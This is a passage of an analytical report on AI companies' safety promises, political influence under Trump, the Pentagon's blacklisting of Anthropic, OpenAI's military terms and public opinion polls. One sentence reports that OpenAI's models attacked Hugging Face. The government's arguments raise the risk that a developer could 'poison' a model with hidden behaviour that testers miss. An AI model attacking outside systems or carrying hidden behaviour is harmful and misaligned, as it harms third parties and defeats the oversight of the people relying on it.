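Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared losing America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler reason, saying Trump "just hates regulation".

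He signed a revised version in private on June 2. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the texts and found two notable changes. The government would get access to models 30 days before their release to trusted partners, down from 90, and the order added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations. Most of the rest stayed the same. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together. Like the draft, the order rules out mandatory licensing.

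At most, Sacks's call gained his side a 12-day delay and 60 fewer days of government access. The lost access matters mainly if testers need more than a month to find a model's dangerous abilities. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document.

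Outsiders cannot tell how much even of this was due to Sacks, because nobody has published a record of the calls. We don't know what he told Trump or whether Trump had already made up his mind. Thirty days might have been Sacks's condition, a compromise with the companies that wanted 14, or a figure that officials preferred anyway. Lobbying disclosures are unlikely to help, because federal law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client. A chief executive who calls the president seldom meets that test. The Presidential Records Act bars the public from requesting the White House's files until 2034, and it lets a president keep some of them closed for longer.

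This secrecy weakens one of the easier checks on safety promises. Anyone can compare a company's public support for regulation with its published letters and registered lobbying, but not with what its chief executive tells the president by phone.

### Why access does not prove influence

Suppose a donor who wants light regulation gives money to a president, gets a meeting, and then gets light regulation. The meeting may have changed the president's mind. Or he may have wanted light regulation all along, which would also explain why the donor supported him. He may have acted without being asked, to please his supporters. Or the donor may have given money for fear of how the president treats companies that give nothing.

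How far safety promises can be trusted depends partly on which explanation is right. If Trump already disliked regulation, federal enforcement would have been weak without any gifts, and a company's donation reveals little about whether it will keep its word. If gifts do change enforcement, a company that gives has some control over the penalty it will face for breaking a promise. If companies give out of fear, they may also drop promises that displease the president.

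Being close to Trump didn't guarantee favorable treatment. The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's chips came within days of the Mar-a-Lago dinner. Two months later, Trump fell out with Musk, his largest donor, and publicly threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies.

Money buys access, at least in Congress. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some of the offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. Because the offices were chosen at random, existing agreement between donors and officials cannot explain the difference. The experiment measured only who got a meeting, not what happened to policy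 afterward.

### What research on political connections can isolate

Economists have tried to measure the value of a political connection by finding events that change the connection but not the company. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used rumors about the health of Suharto, Indonesia's authoritarian president. A Jakarta consulting firm had rated business groups from 1 (least) to 5 (most) by how much they depended on him. Fisman followed the share prices of 79 companies through six episodes of bad news about Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. The better connected a company was, the more its shares fell relative to the others, and the drop was larger when the rumors were worse. He estimated that connections accounted for as much as a quarter of the value of the most dependent companies. The rumors didn't change the companies' operations, so the difference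 is hard to explain except by the expected loss of favors.

Suharto's Indonesia was an extreme case. *Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2006) covers 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries. It counts a company as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was closely related to one. Only 541 companies qualified, and such ties were less common in countries that put more limits on officials' conduct. When an officer or large shareholder entered politics, the company's shares rose a little over 2 percent more than the market would have predicted.

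Studies of American companies have reached different conclusions about whether investors value political connections. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) examined financial companies with ties to Timothy Geithner, who was chosen as Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Shares in these companies gained about 6 percent more than expected from the market's movements on the first full day of trading after the news, and about 12 percent more over ten days. But Fisman and several colleagues applied a similar method to companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney and found that investors placed no value on the connection. Connections may be worth more in a crisis, when officials have wide discretion and little time. AI policy in 2026, made largely through executive orders and licensing decisions, has some of the same features.

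Share prices reflect only what investors expect officials to do. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, Correia (2014) studied actual enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Companies with long-standing political ties through donations and lobbying were less likely to face an enforcement action, and those that did face one received smaller penalties. The donations were not random, so connected companies might have had better lawyers. But leniency was most strongly associated with donations to the politicians with the most leverage over the SEC, which a general difference in the quality of companies or their lawyers would not easily explain.

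Correia's results are the most relevant to AI promises because they concern how likely the authorities are to act and what penalty they impose. But none of these studies covers an AI company.

### Mistral and the French government

AI companies also influence policy under leaders other than Trump and by means other than campaign money. In 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding rules for large general-purpose models, then called foundation models. Mistral, a French company founded that April, objected. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and was one of its founding shareholders.

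In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models in the draft EU AI Act with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially with no sanctions. Mistral and its allies softened the Act but failed to keep binding rules out of it. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, all developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, with exemptions for many open models, and the most powerful models would face stricter requirements on testing and security.

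Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral had misled them by presenting itself as an independent European alternative to the American giants.

France had its own reasons to take Mistral's side. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a French AI champion, and Bpifrance, the state investment bank, had put money into the company. So a well-connected former minister may have persuaded the government, or the government may have been protecting an industry and an investment it already cared about.

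### How executives defend their dealings

Executives often defend their dealings with governments as part of the job. A government that controls exports, electricity and large contracts can cost a company billions, and shareholders would reasonably object if the chief executive refused to talk to it. This is a good defense of Huang's efforts over the H20 chip, but it doesn't apply to Brockman's personal donations. Brockman has described himself as apolitical and his donations as support for AI at a time of bad publicity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*.

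The appeal to shareholders also doesn't make safety promises more believable. If an executive courts a president because it benefits shareholders, the same reason would justify dropping an expensive safeguard.

A better argument for engagement is that someone has to argue for safety from inside. If cautious companies stay away, the president will hear only from people like Sacks. The testing order modestly supports this argument, since OpenAI backed the draft and most of it survived. OpenAI also appears to have permission to seek state regulation, which suggests that a trusted company can get what Fiefia, a legislator from the president's own party, could not.

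But Anthropic backed the same draft with far less goodwill at the White House, and the capabilities of its Mythos model did more to put testing on the agenda than any executive's access to the White House. To judge whether access helped, outsiders would need to know what each executive asked for. OpenAI published its request to override state AI laws in March 2025, but there is no comparable record of what executives told Trump in May 2026.

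## What happens when a government wants a commitment dropped?

The clearest case of a government pressuring an AI company to drop a commitment is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. By February 2026 it was demanding that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the Trump administration moved to cut the company off from the whole federal government. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day.

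### From contract to ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government disputed little of it.

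In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon under the title Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

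Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage national security systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

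Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and gave a different reason for each limit. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A clause that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this too. He objected to autonomous weapons only because current models are not reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

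The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban meant that a company that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude to do its accounts. The Pentagon gave itself six months to change suppliers.

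Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's case

The administration's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military fights, because they were elected and Amodei was not. If a supplier can rule out lawful uses of its product, its executives can veto elected officials' decisions, and the company's next chief executive might use that veto differently.

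Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will be available. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, which would mean the dispute was entirely about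 who decides what uses are allowed.

This is a good argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The argument is much weaker as a reason to punish a company that rejects those terms, especially when the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for about two years.

The administration also argues that a supplier able to alter its model is a security risk. Michael warned in his memo that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon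 would test first.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers instead raised the possibility that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. That worry is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and testers can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the question of whether Anthropic itself could be trusted. A company with strong views about how the military should use AI might have more reason than its rivals to tamper with a model, but Anthropic had stated its views openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

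### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

Lin, in California, heard the case about the older statute and Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. She temporarily blocked all of these measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, denied the company a proper chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at covert sabotage.

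Lin found the security rationale hard to believe because of what officials did at the time. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael was still pursuing a contract the day after the designation. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all commercial dealings with the company. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

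The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. At a hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

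On September 25 the court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because it was his job to weigh the risks of new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the judges did not simply divide by party.

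The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling covers the ban on other agencies using Claude and the wider boycott. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast,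 and the court could rehear the case without overturning the ruling.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Anthropic shares two of them. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. On March 2, after criticism, it published an additional passage on surveillance.

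| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two uses are off limits even if they are lawful | The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
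| Means of catching a breach | None | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and its staff are involved |

The wording differs most on weapons. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let a weapon attack without human control, Anthropic's limit would still forbid using Claude in it, but OpenAI's wording would not obviously forbid anything. One of OpenAI's two answers is that it supplies its models only through the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. This would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but perhaps not a weapon with a reliable link to a data center.

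OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not where it refers to "Department policy" in general, so a court might have to decide whether that includes later policies.

The two companies are closer on surveillance. OpenAI's added passage covers the tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data, which was Amodei's main example of something harmful but legal. It is broader than Anthropic's limit in one way, because it is not confined to "mass" surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the passage applies to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover information about Americans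 that the military collects while looking for something else. The government could also cite the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" to argue that any lawful program is acceptable.

OpenAI has the advantage in enforcement. Its safety software could detect a forbidden use, and the company says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Anthropic prohibited more, but its limits were only written terms. The public cannot check compliance under either arrangement, so outsiders have to take the word of the company or the Pentagon.

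OpenAI's deal also undermines the government's argument about security. The Pentagon signed it even though OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software on a live military system. If the danger is a supplier that can interfere with a model during an operation, that control makes OpenAI a greater risk than Anthropic was.

The Decoder reported that everyone was trying to work out why the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. OpenAI had conceded the principle of "all lawful purposes", which may have been what Hegseth wanted most. It also had better relations with Trump. Brockman was a major donor to Trump's super PAC, though nobody has published evidence that the money affected the contract. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, and he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".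 He later apologized for the memo, which he had written within hours of Trump's announcement, according to a statement from Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

### What Anthropic's promise did not cover

Anthropic's stand was popular, and users pushed the Claude app to the top of the App Store, but the company had never promised to stay out of war. In the statement refusing Hegseth's demand, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, and he called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". The company's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and its limit on autonomous weapons does not apply if a human chooses the target, even if the choice is a bad one.

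A 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab showed how much this leaves out. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

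Amodei was probably right about the red lines, given how narrowly Anthropic had drawn them. His uncertainty about the facts is more troubling. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it also could not know whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits. The company kept its promise in the sense that it refused to sign the limits away, but no public evidence shows whether the military always observed them.

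### Limits that companies dropped on their own

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted those words, though it still told users not to develop weapons or harm people. It announced a clearer set of policies without drawing attention to the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later.

OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said the old wording had left unclear whether it could do national security work that fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But it could have solved that problem with an exception for defensive work. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract as large as Anthropic's.

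In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published a pledge listing AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Ten months later, Google's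 Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform.

There is no public evidence that a government demanded either change. OpenAI made its change under Biden, so it can hardly have been a favor to Trump. Google made its change two weeks after Trump's second inauguration and may have wanted to please him, but its commercial reasons were enough. The military was becoming a large customer, and rivals were willing to serve it. In the earlier model's terms, G, the gain a company gives up by keeping its promise, had grown.

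Companies are entitled to change their policies, and helping an elected government defend the country is a legitimate aim. But both companies could drop their limits by editing a web page, without breaking a contract or a law. Competition led them to do what Hegseth wanted to force Anthropic to do with his threats, and it caused much less controversy.

Anthropic could keep its promise for longer partly because it had promised less than OpenAI and Google. A ban on all military use, or on all weapons, rules out a great deal of business. Anthropic's two limits ruled out uses that the Pentagon said it did not want.

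### The price of refusing

The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told Lin that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be about 20 times the contract's maximum annual value, so the threat came mostly from the blacklisting. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

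The lawsuits therefore matter even to companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon. A company can work out what a promise will cost, and decide whether to keep it, if the government is only allowed to take its own business elsewhere. But if the government is also allowed to frighten off the company's other customers, K (the cost a government imposes on a company that keeps its word) could be more than any company could bear. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

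So far Anthropic has suffered much less harm than officials threatened, even allowing for the Commerce Department's separate action against its models in June. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, and the government itself cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring as a sign that the label had done little harm. But Amodei could not have known this on February 26, so his refusal is better evidence than any statement about safety that Anthropic valued the two limits. He may also have had a commercial motive, because giving in might have driven away staff and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its principles.

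It is also only one decision, and a poor basis for predicting Anthropic's future conduct. The company had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations. It was still exchanging drafts with Michael in March, and outsiders don't know what a final contract would have said. The dispute had also drawn national attention, which made giving in more embarrassing than quietly changing a usage policy would be.

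Amodei's reason for the limit on autonomous weapons may also stop applying. He objected that today's models are unreliable, so Anthropic could decide in a year or two that its models are good enough and drop the limit without contradicting anything he said. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether that judgment was honest or just convenient, particularly if a large contract depended on it.

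OpenAI and Google each gave up a limit when military work became attractive, but that doesn't prove that either would give up every limit under pressure. OpenAI says it would end its contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, and nobody has yet seen it face that choice.

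## Do political ties change how the public sees safety promises?

When a company breaks a voluntary promise, the damage to its reputation depends on customers and voters, who may judge the company by its conduct or by the politicians it is close to.

### What Americans tell pollsters

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, just before the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic. Pew asked how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, when Biden was president. The table gives the percentages who answered "not too much" or none, and counts people who lean toward a party as members of it.

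| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The government | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Majorities in both parties distrust both institutions. Overall trust in companies stayed the same only because Republicans became more trusting while Democrats became less so.

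Other polls are also unfavorable to the industry. In September 2026, nearly three in four Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that tech firms were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Most voters do not trust tech executives to make decisions in society's best interests, Johnson wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 63 percent of adults in a Pew poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll in October. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between the two polls, apparently without changing many minds about the pace of AI.

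Republican voters want more regulation of AI than Trump does. *AI Topline* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on interviews with 1,330 people in February and March. They were asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 53 percent said too little and 7 percent said too much, while 77 percent of Democrats said too little. In a poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 43 percent of Trump voters opposed a plan to block state AI laws through military spending legislation, and 25 percent supported it.

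People can easily say they favor safety in a poll, so questions that include a trade-off are more useful. Balara (2025) reported on a Fox News survey that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach.

None of these questions shows whether an executive's political ties change anyone's belief in a safety promise. In November 2026, for example, YouGov (2026) asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" Someone who gave a low rating might have been thinking of the leaders' donations to Trump, job losses, or a chatbot that gave bad advice.

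In a December 2025 poll of about 1,800 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 54 percent thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech, and 26 percent thought it was not. When asked who benefits most from the president's AI policies, 49 percent chose Big Tech and 7 percent chose ordinary consumers and families. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against these companies, so it had a stake in the result. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether people believe the companies' safety promises, because a person can think Google is too close to Trump and still believe that it tests its models.

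An experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply. Researchers would show all participants the same safety promise from a tech executive, tell a random half that the executive had donated to the president, and compare how many in each half believed the promise. Studies of how executives' politics affect sales and opinions provide less direct evidence.

### Musk's politics and Tesla's sales

The largest measured effect comes from Tesla. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many sales the company lost because of its chief executive's politics. Tesla also had aging models and new competitors, so a fall in sales alone would not show that politics was the cause. The Yale economists therefore compared monthly registrations from March 2020 to April 2025 across counties with different shares of Democratic voters. If the cars had simply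 become less attractive, sales should have weakened in Democratic and Republican counties alike.

Tesla sales were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones until October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. After that, the trend reversed.

The economists estimated Tesla's lost sales in two ways. First, they assumed that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued in a straight line, which gave a loss of about 1 million cars by April 2025. Second, they compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. Assuming that every lost Tesla sale went to one of those rivals, they estimated a loss of 1.26 million cars, or 83 percent of Tesla's actual sales in the period.

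Both methods measure the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so they miss any effect Musk had on Republicans. The economists assumed this effect was zero and checked the assumption against a March 2025 poll. Among Democratic voters, 71 percent said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one. Among Republican voters, 3 percent said he drew them toward the cars and 7 percent said he put them off. Adjusting for these answers changes the estimated loss by less than a tenth.

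The study is good evidence that an executive's politics can cost a company a great deal, but much weaker evidence about the effects of an alliance with a president. The losses began well before Musk spent money on the 2024 election, so they also reflect mass layoffs at Twitter and its looser rules on extremist posts. Democrats who refuse to buy a Tesla may also still believe the car is safe.

### Experiments on executives' statements

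In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, Toffel and Chatterji (2019) used two experiments to study what happens when chief executives take positions on public issues. One concerned Apple's Tim Cook, who had criticized an Indiana religious freedom law because it would allow discrimination against gay people. Support for the law was 50 percent when respondents read a generic statement about it and 40 percent when they learned that Cook opposed it, according to Quartz's *When Tim Cook speaks out on social issues, it helps his cause*. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by WRAL TechWire, Cook's stand also made people more inclined to buy Apple products, especially if they supported same-sex marriage.

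Attaching a well-known name to a policy can change what people think of it. Attaching Trump's name to a safety promise would plausibly have a similar effect, but that is an extrapolation. Cook was opposing a law rather than asking people to believe something about his own company, and people who say they are more likely to buy a phone may not buy one.

Hou and Poliquin (2023), in *The effects of CEO activism*, used mobile phone location data to count visits to large retailers whose chief executives had called for gun control after two mass shootings. Over the next four weeks, visits fell by about 3 percent overall and 5 percent in the most conservative counties, but did not change in the most liberal ones. The effect was gone within ten weeks.

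Shoppers quickly forgave retailers for a single statement, but the gap in Tesla's sales kept widening for two and a half years as Musk gave buyers new reasons to be angry. If an AI executive attends one White House dinner, any public anger will probably fade quickly, as it did for the retailers.

### How users reacted to OpenAI's Pentagon deal

The Pentagon agreements of early 2026 gave consumers an unusually clear choice between Anthropic, which had clashed with Trump, and OpenAI, which had just made a deal with his administration. On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower data reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another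 51 percent on Saturday, and the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

These percentages make the revolt look larger than it was, because Lee does not give the number of uninstalls on an ordinary day. ChatGPT's daily US users fell only about 2 percent from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action, but OpenClaw AI notes that this included people who had only shared something on social media. eWeek's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US App Store Amid Pentagon AI Dispute* put ChatGPT's users at nearly a billion, so OpenAI would have lost about 0.15 percent of its users even if all 1.5 million people had quit.

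ChatGPT had retaken first place in the App Store by March 9, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). Rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so this does not mean that the people who left had come back. Figures for daily use suggest a more lasting change. Among the seven largest chatbot apps, Claude's share of daily users rose from roughly 4 percent in February to 10 percent in March, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7 percent, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

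Much of this might have happened anyway. March was ChatGPT's fourth monthly decline in a row. Before the deal, Fortune (2026) reported that, by another Apptopia measure, ChatGPT's share of the app market had dropped from 69.1 percent to 45.3 percent in a year. Claude's US share had more than doubled in February, a month that was nearly over when the blacklisting came, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl. The dispute probably sped up Claude's growth, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

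They also don't show why people switched. Some may have doubted OpenAI's red lines, while others may have disliked Trump or objected to any large government contract for AI. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that more voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI in the survey.

### How the same tie can help or hurt

When a tech executive allies with a president, people who distrust the president may suspect that the company has paid for protection and that nobody will punish it for breaking its safety promises. The same alliance can reassure the president's supporters, because they see the executive with a leader they trust.

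Pew's figures fit both effects. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Republicans with little confidence in AI companies fell by 7 points, while the share of Democrats rose by 6. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The Harris Poll (2026), which collected these scores, attributes Republicans' trust partly to the administration's embrace of AI. But it attributes Democrats' skepticism largely to fears about jobs, economic disruption and concentrated power, which a company can provoke without supporting any politician.

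When an executive's politics reassure people, the effect seems to show up more in what they tell pollsters than in what they buy. Musk's politics drew hardly any Republicans to Tesla, and liberals did not shop more at stores whose executives backed gun control. A company that courts a president may therefore lose customers on one side without gaining many on the other.

Trump also has limited credibility to lend on this subject. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure rather than opposed. In AI, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, but only 28 percent said Trump did, while 42 percent said he prioritized innovation.

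A clash with a leader is just as ambiguous. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic deserved applause for standing up to the government over its ethics. A cynic could answer that the fight was the best advertising Anthropic ever had. Both may be right, since a company can profit from a stand it took on principle. Amodei refused before anyone knew how users would react. But other executives have now seen that a public fight with Trump can attract customers, so the next one will be weaker evidence of principle. When several executives called for a slowdown that September, many people suspected their motives too.

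### Does public trust follow the evidence?

The companies' safety records don't easily explain the partisan shift in Pew's figures, because Republicans and Democrats were judging the same industry over the same two years and their views moved in opposite directions. They may have understood "responsibly" differently, but the change of president is a simpler explanation.

Users' reaction to the Pentagon deal was only slightly better informed. They reasonably rewarded Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits. But ChatGPT uninstalls peaked before OpenAI published its additional terms on surveillance on March 2, and probably few users considered that OpenAI was better able than Anthropic to detect a forbidden use. Users also reacted far less when OpenAI quietly deleted its ban on military uses in January 2024. According to Pew, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 23 percent that year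 to 44 percent in 2026.

Public anger may still have had some effect, since OpenAI published those extra terms after the criticism. Concern for their reputation probably restrains companies most when a decision is sudden, public and easy to understand. Users are unlikely to boycott a company for cutting its safety testing from six weeks to two, because they will not know about it.

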